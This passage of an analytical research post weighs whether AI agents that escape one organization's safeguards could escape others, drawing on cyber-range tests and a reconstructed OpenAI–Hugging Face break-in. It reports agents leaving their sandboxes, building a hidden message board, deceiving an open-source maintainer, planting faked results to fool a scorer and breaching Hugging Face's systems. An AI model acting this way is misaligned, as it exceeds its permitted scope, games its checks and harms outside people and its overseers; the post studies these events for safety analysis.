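The post finds a little evidence for the contingent view in the component that remains after general capability. That component is only borderline significant, but Anthropic's models dominate one end of it. They do well at agent tasks such as operating a computer, and less well at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The post also notes that developers spend heavily on specialized training data, which would be odd if improvement in one area spread freely to the rest. It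 proposes a better test, a benchmark of an unusual skill that no model has trained on, but outsiders don't know what the models have trained on. Epoch AI still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*.

The contingent view is still not very reassuring about escapes. Even if developers never train a model to escape, they do train it to write code and operate computers, and much of an escape consists of those tasks.

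### Jagged profiles

The idea of jaggedness comes from people who used AI models and found their failures hard to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reports that Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 field experiment. Management consultants in the experiment did substantially better with AI on some realistic tasks and worse on others that appeared similar. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, citing a paper by Gans.

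Researchers have since used "jaggedness" for several kinds of unevenness. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists cases where larger models do worse than smaller ones, where more reasoning lowers accuracy, and where performance collapses once a problem passes a certain complexity. Even a small change in a prompt's wording can turn a right answer into a confident wrong one.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, one of the more recent studies, estimates eight kinds of ability in AI systems. Language, memory for facts and social cognition were among the strongest. Action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. The systems differed in overall level but had broadly the same strengths and weaknesses.

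No study seems to have followed profiles over time to see whether they even out. The stronger systems had much the same peaks and dips as the weaker ones, which suggests that profiles had not evened out by 2026, though this only compares systems at one moment. Krakauer's figures suggest that models may be diverging from one another. On four benchmarks, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after the arrival of models trained to reason at length. The last figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer doesn't claim statistical support for a second factor.

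Individual gaps in ability often close quickly. Epoch AI reports that the best models tend to approach the top score on a benchmark within one to three years. People write benchmarks largely to measure what current models can't do, so the weaknesses known at any time are also the ones developers are about to work on.

### The same ranking with different results

AI ability can be jagged and still show a strong general factor. Before a factor analysis, researchers usually rescale each test so that the average model scores zero, which hides any weakness that every model shares. If all models were terrible at avoiding alerts, and the better models were only slightly less terrible, a test of avoiding alerts could still fit the general factor perfectly.

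Suppose ten models try to escape from two sets of sandboxes. The old set has well-known flaws, which engineers have fixed in the new set. The models' success rates run from 45% to 90% in steps of 5 points on the old sandboxes, and from 1% to 10% in steps of 1 point on the new ones. If the models rank in the same order on both sets, the correlation is 1 and a single factor accounts for 100% of the variance, even though the best model escapes 90% of the old sandboxes and only 10% of the new ones.

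Large differences like this occur even within one subject. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini, a model from August 2025, scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Both benchmarks are part of the same general index.

In the formula from the gradual threshold model, a 90% success rate means the system's ability, *A*, exceeds the safeguard's strength, *S*, by about 2.2 units, and a 10% rate means it falls short by the same amount. The repaired sandboxes are therefore about 4.4 units stronger. Factor analysis gives some support to using one number for *A*, but it does not measure *S*. Even if premise 2 is entirely true and one general ability is behind every kind of escape, the system could still fail at the next organization if premise 3 is false.

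A strong general factor supports an inference from one system to another on the same target. If a mid-ranked model escapes Birch's sandbox, the models ranked above it probably can too. But the argument depends mostly on inferring from one target to another for the same system, which requires knowing how hard the other target is.

Ho and colleagues' method estimates a benchmark's difficulty only from results on that benchmark. It also works badly when almost every model fails, so they think it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks. A safeguard that has never failed would pose the same problem. Its record would show that current systems can't defeat it, but give little indication of how far they are from doing so.

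### Whether cyber skill follows general ability

Most of these studies barely test the ability to break into computers. The closest test in Ilić and Gignac's study was a set of multiple-choice questions on computer security, which they combined into one score with questions on marketing and general facts. Answering such questions is very different from finding a flaw in a live system.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a cyber version of its general index. The general index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34. The two indexes use comparable scales, so a model with a higher cyber score than general score does better on cyber tasks than its other results would suggest. However, the scaling forces every field to advance at the same overall pace, so the index can't show whether cyber skill has grown faster or slower than general ability over the long run.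 There also seems to be no published figure for how closely the two scores correlate across models.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Epoch AI found, across 17 benchmarks, a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category. If cyber skill behaves like the other categories, a model's general score should be a useful but imperfect guide to it. Ruan and colleagues identified programming ability, which is close to hacking, as the main driver of agent performance. But the component that separates Anthropic's models from the rest also concerns agent tasks, so general scores may be least reliable for the skills an escape would require.

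Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models can score low on the index despite being very capable in their own field. A model built for security work might be one of these, so a low general score offers little reassurance. Tests on simulated networks give more direct evidence because they run the same system against different defenses.

### What a weak spot is worth

The jaggedness reply is right that one serious weakness can stop an escape that needs several skills. Suppose an escape takes five steps, and a system has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of four steps but only a 10% chance of avoiding alerts, the fifth. If the steps are independent and the system gets one attempt, it has about an 8% chance of escaping.

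At an organization where nobody checks the alerts, the system needs only the four steps it is good at, and it escapes about 81% of the time. Uneven ability therefore protects only the organizations whose safeguards happen to test a skill the AI is weak at. It can also mislead an organization that catches an AI making a clumsy mistake, which may credit all its defenses when only one of them worked.

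The protection may also not last. If the next model avoids alerts 60% of the time, with no change in its other skills, the chance of escaping from the careful organization rises from 8% to about 49%. An improvement that looks small on average could have this effect if it were concentrated in avoiding alerts. Repeated attempts can also make up for a weakness, but they help less with avoiding alerts, where one failure may end the run, than with a task like guessing how an unfamiliar program works.

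An organization also cannot easily know which of a model's weak spots its safeguards rely on. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes these failures as local and opaque, so a model that fails at a task in one form may succeed when the task looks slightly different. A safeguard that relies on such a failure could stop working after a seemingly minor change.

On the other hand, if the profiles of different developers' systems have the same shape, an organization that tests for a shared weakness would protect itself against all of those systems. Defenders would have good reason to find weaknesses that have lasted through several generations of models and build safeguards around them. The workplace profiles suggest that planning might be one such weakness. But the systems would also share strengths, so a safeguard that one developer's system gets through easily would probably not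 be much use against the others.

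## Controlled tests of the same AI systems against different defences

The most direct way to test premise 2 is to run the same AI system against different targets. AISI has come closest to doing this with its cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an AI agent has to carry out a whole attack, from exploring the network to taking control of it.

In these tests the agent attacks a network on its tester's instructions, so they are most relevant to whether Heron could break into Birch. Getting out of Alder's sandbox takes many of the same skills, but the tests are only a rough guide to whether Heron could do it.

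### Two networks without defenders

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI later gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

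Ten attempts are too few to rank these systems. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as that between 3 and 6 would appear by chance more than a third of the time. A second developer's model could complete the same attack within weeks of the first, which matters more because premise 4 allows for an equally able system in place of the one that escaped.

In a long attack, a small improvement at each step also greatly raises the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a system would need to succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time to finish 3 attempts in 10, and about 98.4% of the time to finish 6. So an organization that saw a model fail most of its attempts would have little idea how soon that could change.

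Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but the May version did in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had.

AISI noted that in the April test on Cooling Tower, the model got stuck on the parts that were ordinary IT. Its failure is therefore little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems, or of whether skill at attacking office networks carries over to them.

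The April failure is also unsurprising under the gradual threshold model. On that model's curve, the May results imply that Cooling Tower is about 1.25 units harder than The Last Ones. A system that finishes The Last Ones 30% of the time should therefore finish Cooling Tower about 11% of the time, with about a one in three chance of failing ten attempts in a row. So a single general ability could easily have produced both the success and the failure, but with so few attempts, several separate abilities could have produced them too.

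Both ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and the agents were not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI said in April that it therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and The Decoder said the same question was open for GPT-5.5. If current systems are bad at avoiding alerts, these two ranges would not have revealed it.

### A hardened network

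AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defense agency, helped review its security. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated machine for administrators, and automated protection on its computers. Most importantly, the designers planted no route in, so the agent had to find weaknesses they didn't know about. In The Last Ones, they had planted the weaknesses themselves.

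AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth run lost to an infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A system with a true success rate below about 78% would be unlikely to succeed twelve times in a row.

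This is much better evidence of ability than most escapes because GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker system, could not do the same. How the models worked also gives some support to the "deep" explanation of general ability, in which skill extends beyond the tasks a model has trained on. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes them forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments they designed, and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen on any earlier range. There was no planted solution, so the models can't simply have recognized a familiar puzzle.

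However, the network was easier to attack than AISI intended. A configuration mistake gave the models access to internal systems at the start, though no login details, so they skipped breaking in from outside, which Heron would have to do at Birch. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. AISI had also turned off one of the standard Windows protections for technical reasons, and no security staff, human or AI, were there to respond.

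AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The models could indeed improve on these results with better tools, a larger budget or a human guide. But they might do worse against a real company, which could have stronger barriers or somebody watching them.

A watchful security team might make a difference, because it would have many hours to notice an attack. The median run lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. But a median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, so an attacker that could pay for computing could afford to try again many times after being caught.

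AISI had not yet run any other company's models on Zero Energy when it published these results. The results therefore don't show how Mythos Preview, which completed both undefended ranges, would do against a hardened one.

### Single targets

Ranges are expensive to build, so there are only a few. Tests on single pieces of software allow many more targets. The security company Irregular tests models against current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 14% of the time on easy tasks and 15% on medium ones, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% and 30% of the time.

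A single number for ability fits these results badly. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy and medium tasks, so on the simple curve GPT-6 Astra should have improved about equally on both. Instead, its odds of success were more than ten times GPT-5.6 Sol's on the easy tasks but only about 2.4 times on the medium ones. The medium tasks may need some skill that improved less, or chance may explain part of the difference if the groups are small. Either way, a forecast based only on the easy results would have overestimated GPT-6 Astra's performance on the medium tasks.

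ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's models were working on when they broke into Hugging Face, has 898 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. Of these, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any model. If those tasks are solvable, every system still fails against a good share of targets, but some may be impossible for any model, present or future. At least one model solved each of the other 700, but different models may have solved different tasks, so this doesn't show that any one model could solve all 700.

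AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to test whether agents can break out of their containers. Agents succeed less often in the more difficult scenarios.

### What systems do without instructions

In a cyber range, the tester tells the system to attack, whereas premise 4 requires a system to go after targets that nobody assigned to it. AISI already knew that every model it tested sometimes cheated on cybersecurity tasks, but in July 2026 it found agents doing this to real people.

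AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models and two cyber ranges. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters for blocking dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

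The agents escaped in the sense that they went beyond the limits of the test, but they did not have to break out of a sandbox because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. They reached outside systems but did not keep running beyond AISI's control. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first security alert.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs in total, about nine each. A model that took such actions as often as Mythos 5 would have about a one in eight chance of taking none in nine runs.

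The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. The rate for Mythos 5 may therefore partly reflect one agent's influence on others. This matters for premise 4 because an attempt by one copy of a system could make attempts by other copies more likely, even if the copies are not connected inside the operator's network.

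AISI's mistakes contributed to this behaviour. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. The agents also hadn't been specifically told to leave outsiders alone. But in some runs they behaved this way even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour.

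No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, not even the agents that were willing to deceive strangers. They may have thought the solution to their task was elsewhere. If so, an AI system that is willing to break rules at one organization won't necessarily attack the next one it encounters, because it would also need some reason to think the attack would help with its task.

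In September 2026 AISI reported on a simulation of similar behavior, in which the agents could not reach any real target. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

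The rate of completed attacks depends on both willingness and skill, much like the two factors in Bouke's formula. If GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had both tried in 40% of runs, the reported rates would mean that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73% of its tries and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 16%, even though they were equally willing. AISI does say that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate, but the gap in completed attacks doesn't show how much more willing it was.

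GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It is therefore hard to say whether it respected limits more or less than the older models did. A human supervisor might have prevented some of the attacks by answering "no", but only at an organization where a person reads the requests.

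OpenAI reports that in its own tests GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. This need not contradict AISI's result, because OpenAI's tests included a simulation based on its own coding work, whereas AISI was looking for a kind of failure that had already happened. A model could behave better in ordinary work but worse in a situation that resembles a past incident. The unusual situations matter more for premise 4, because a developer that runs a model millions of times will encounter some of them.

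AISI's main reservation about the simulation is that a model may notice that its surroundings are not real. It might then behave better because it suspects somebody is assessing it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Hiding the test from the model is difficult. In another AISI exercise, an open-source agent in a sandbox worked out which organization was running it, despite the staff's initial countermeasures.

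### Staying outside

A system that can copy itself gets more chances to reach other organizations. AISI tests parts of self-replication separately, and the success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

However, an average over separate tasks can hide a necessary step that models fail. When AISI published its replication benchmark, RepliBench, in April 2025, models could rent computing power and copy out weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

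In December 2025 AISI said that it had seen early signs of self-replication abilities only under tightly controlled experimental conditions, and that no model it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior, as Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports. The July 2026 runs have since made the second claim out of date, although those agents were deceiving people to finish a task, not trying to copy themselves. The replication results also predate Mythos Preview and both Astra models, so they probably understate what the best systems can do now.

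### Real organizations and live defenders

In July, AISI's agents could reach the live internet, where they met defenders that AISI's ranges lacked. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code had not agreed to take part in a test. Another member of the public suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. Mythos 5's most serious attempts failed against this kind of ordinary caution, which supports the reply that some targets are better defended than others. AISI was less reassured, because in several cases the attempts failed narrowly and only because people were alert. No technical barrier was in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent if those people missed it.

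AISI has also tested models on a real system, its own research platform. For under £150, one model found a weakness that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They compared the skills involved to those that the ranges test, so skill in simulations seems to carry over to at least one real network. But AISI had invited the search, nobody was trying to stop it, and it let staff find the weakness before an attacker did.

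It is unclear whether real companies are easier or harder targets than Zero Energy. The simulated network was small, had no real users or neglected old systems, and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organizations rely on cloud services. An attacker would have more to learn about a larger, messier network, but would probably also find more ways in. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought the simulation might be more secure than many live networks. But he warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, and said it provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

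So the tests support premise 2 more strongly for networks that nobody is watching, including at least one hardened network, than for organizations in general. The best-defended developers presumably have staff who watch for intruders, and the claim that an AI would escape everywhere has to hold even for them.

AISI also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards when it tested the Astra models, as it had in July. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the public could do with the released versions. They may be a better guide to what could happen if a model escaped from its developer, because developers and testers sometimes switch off the same safeguards to measure what a model can do. OpenAI had done this before its models broke into Hugging Face.

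## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented escape so far. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, 2026, before anyone there knew whose AI was responsible. OpenAI, whose models were responsible, published its technical report in late August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they learned at OpenAI's offices from the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, and Greenblatt is from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

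In the ExploitGym test, each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access. Most of what went wrong inside OpenAI involved an internal store from which agents could fetch software packages. OpenAI ran this store on an outside supplier's software. Many of the sandboxes shared the store, which could fetch files from the internet.

### Warning signs and a first repair

The behavior began in training, two months before the break-in. On May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to get online through the package store, but it left a file there. On May 12 another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file, and the next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet through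 a flaw in the store. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI discovered both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw in the package store and made themselves its administrators. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. The test continued for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed the store late on July 4.

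Responders then discovered that agents had controlled the store, and took it offline. Over July 5 and 6 they set up a fresh copy, revoked a credential that many of the sandboxes had shared, blocked the functions that contained the flaw, and reported the flaw to the supplier. But the leaders of the incident response still did not realize that the agents had built a message board, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

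### A second route out

On July 6, three attempts to get online through the rebuilt store failed. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, another attempt succeeded. That evening an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages in the store, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

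Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended, so they looked for a way to trick the program that scored them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found one within four hours. This method let them work out the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the answer. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Because of this misunderstanding, they attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find clues there about how the scorer worked.

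On July 10 an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early on July 11 it exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets, which exposed some of the company's own credentials. That afternoon agents began running their own code on one of Hugging Face's production workers, which process users' data. From that worker, they gained administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours.

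About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of their actions, according to its summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. Many agents had stopped at once at about 01:30 on July 12, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed them.

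OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity connected with the package store. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had taken over a machine that the store ran on and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. At 17:34, one agent solved its assigned task in the intended way.

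OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison's account of a talk by OpenAI, the company learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because an attacker had used them.

The models ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the runs, and nothing in its account suggests that they copied their own weights elsewhere. However, besides gaining access to systems, the agents left footholds that later models could use. On July 19, a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access.

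### How far to trust the accounts

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover the events of May and July 19, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Their findings are therefore strong evidence about the agents' goals and how they cooperated, which matters for premise 4. Premise 1 depends heavily on the quality of the sandbox, and the main source for that is OpenAI itself.

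They also could not run the model that did most of the work, an unreleased research model that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Most of that went on reading roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. Wijk and colleagues largely delegated this job to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because at least 96 contained faked command results that agents had planted while practicing how to fool the scorer. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious.

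A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has after a crash.

The companies have also revised their accounts. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several changes, including OpenAI's later statement that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. The accounts differ on the agents' motives. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their tests. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it found that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. Wijk and colleagues' evidence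 is probably better, since Hugging Face could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

### Evidence of ability

Agents repeatedly found previously unknown flaws in commercial software that OpenAI had not written. In its release notes, the supplier credits OpenAI with finding eight flaws (Willison, 2026). OpenAI may have found some of these during its later investigation, but it attributes several directly to the agents.

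In July, OpenAI repaired the flaw it knew about, which slowed the agents by days at most. They were back online less than two days after OpenAI brought up the rebuilt store, and on July 13 they used another previously unknown flaw to regain administrator rights.

However, the research model had practiced against this barrier. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents could talk to each other and get online through the package store. Some of its training had rewarded it for probing its surroundings when the intended tools did not work, and this probing became more frequent over at least one training run. Its success against the store therefore fits the "contingent" explanation of general ability, in which skill extends about as far as training has. That success is weaker evidence of how the model would do against a safeguard it had never encountered.

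Hugging Face is a better test of premise 2 because its production systems were a different kind of target and a different organization built them. They were not entirely unfamiliar, since agents in an unrelated training run had used exposed credentials in May to create a repository on Hugging Face's platform. But using a public website with exposed credentials is much easier than taking over the machines behind it, and OpenAI found no sign that the two events were connected.

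The incident also allows a rough comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that never solved AISI's hardened network. About 5% of the agents involved ran on it. One of them ran code on a Hugging Face worker by a method that an agent running the research model had already used, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempt to extend its access. This shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could repeat an important step, but not that it could have discovered the step without help.

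Sharing made the agents more capable as a group than any of them would have been alone. Wijk and colleagues think that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones by themselves. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the results. In the threshold model, *A* would here have to measure the group's ability, so another organization that ran only a few copies of the same model at a time would face a lower *A*.

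OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the escape is weaker evidence of skill than an escape by an agent tested alone would be. Suppose there were 20,000 agents and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If their attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 86% of the time, and it could then share its method with the others on their message board. The escape was probably not a one-in-ten-thousand fluke, though, because on July 9 two agents separately broke out of the inner layer of their sandboxes.

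### The lapses and who was responsible for them

OpenAI's clearest lapse was letting the test continue after the June 27 alert, even though staff had identified the test as the source and seen what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the alert among several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

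The shared credential was another lapse. The agents used it to set up their first message board and, on June 26, to become administrators. But OpenAI had withdrawn it from new tests before the second escape, so it can't explain how the agents got out in July. The deeper weakness, which OpenAI's repairs left in place, was that agents in supposedly separate sandboxes could all reach one service connected to the internet.

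OpenAI had also deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software setup of its coding product, and their tendency to attack out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. In Bouke's formula, this is mostly a change in *a*, the chance that an agent makes an attempt. The result suggests that the same model could be far less dangerous at a customer's site than in a test like this one, though the figure is OpenAI's own.

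Impossible tasks also raised *a*. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 22% of ExploitGym that no model has ever solved.

Others besides OpenAI also had security lapses. Users of Hugging Face and another service had left working credentials where anyone could find them. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running an application that anyone could use without logging in, and the agents took it over as a base for their attack. According to Dubach, this customer's version had an opening that the standard version doesn't have. Hugging Face's dataset processing had two weaknesses that let outsiders run code, and the company closed both afterwards.

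The agents got as far as they did only because several organizations made mistakes. That can support either side. Each mistake was avoidable, so better practice might have stopped the agents at several points. But the agents found a weakness everywhere they needed one, and most of these weaknesses were ordinary mistakes that other organizations probably make too.

### What held

Not every barrier failed, and some held for a while before agents found a way through or around them.

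| Barrier | Whose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inner layer of the sandbox | OpenAI | Two agents broke out separately on July 9 |
| Control on outgoing connections | OpenAI | Blocked a direct attempt, but the agent got online through the package store |
| Administrator rights on the package store | OpenAI | Failed on June 26, held against attempts after the repair, failed again on July 13 |
| Isolation of customers from each other and the platform | Modal | Held |
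| Dataset processing | Hugging Face | Failed on July 11 |
| Access rights inside the cluster | Hugging Face | Stopped a GPT-5.6 Sol agent, but agents running the research model got further |
| Detection and lockout | Hugging Face | Ended the agents' access on July 13 |

These failures matter as much to the argument as the agents' successes, because an AI has not escaped everywhere if even one organization holds out. Incident reports usually leave such failures out, but here one record includes both the failures and the successes of the same agents in the same week.

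The best example is Modal, which said its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The agents had full control inside one customer's container (a closed compartment on a shared machine), and they had already broken out of a container at OpenAI. If they tried to break out of the one at Modal and failed, that would be strong evidence that premise 2 or premise 3 is false. But OpenAI describes no such attempt. The agents' goal was a convenient place to work from, which they already had, so Modal's isolation may have held only because nobody tested it.

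The refusals at Hugging Face are better evidence, because an agent there tried to get wider access and failed. They also show that the outcome depends heavily on which system is trying, since the barrier that stopped GPT-5.6 Sol did not stop the stronger model for long.

OpenAI's control on outgoing connections worked as designed and refused the direct connection, but the agent went around it within hours. A barrier that blocks only one of two routes offers little protection, even if nobody breaks it. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and now recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that an intruder has to get past all of them.

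Hugging Face's detection of the attack was probably the most important success. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that AI tools sorting through the company's security alerts flagged a pattern that pointed to an intrusion. Most of the attack took place over a weekend, and the company later improved its paging so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day. It found no tampering with its public models, public datasets or published software.

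Its investigators lost some time because the commercial AI models they first tried refused to analyze the attack data. The models' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, and they say it finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first ran code on its machines. OpenAI's July alert came more than 11 days after its agents got online. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because real attacks are hard to spot in a research system full of agents that are supposed to be hacking. But the large difference between two organizations facing the same agents is evidence against premise 3 as it applies to detection.

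A few agents also chose to hold back. One recognized the attack as malicious and refused to join. Another wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a different agent objected that this would be social engineering. No organization could rely on such restraint, because more than 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack and none tried to alert a human.

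### What the incident says about the next escape

The incident partly supports premise 1. A lapse made the first compromise easier and poor design left a way out, but getting through still required previously unknown flaws. An ordinary system might have used the exposed passwords but would probably have got stuck at the package store.

The agents' success at Hugging Face, a target quite unlike a sandbox, gives some support to Premise 2. But Hugging Face is unusually exposed because it has to process files that strangers upload. The success is weaker evidence about a company that accepts no such files, or about the inner defenses of another AI developer.

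On premise 4, the agents were clearly willing to attack outsiders. Most understood that the attack was outside their task, but they carried on because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing the same. They chose targets that seemed useful for beating the test rather than attacking whatever they could reach, and they appear to have lost interest in Hugging Face partly because they learned nothing there about the scorer. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents like these would threaten another AI developer mainly if they expected to find something useful there.

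The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence than most because the agents chose Hugging Face for what it might contain, not because its defenses looked weak. This makes it closer to a test at an organization named in advance than to a news report of whichever organization happened to fail. Some selection effect remains, because OpenAI says the agents also made a variety of unsuccessful attempts elsewhere.

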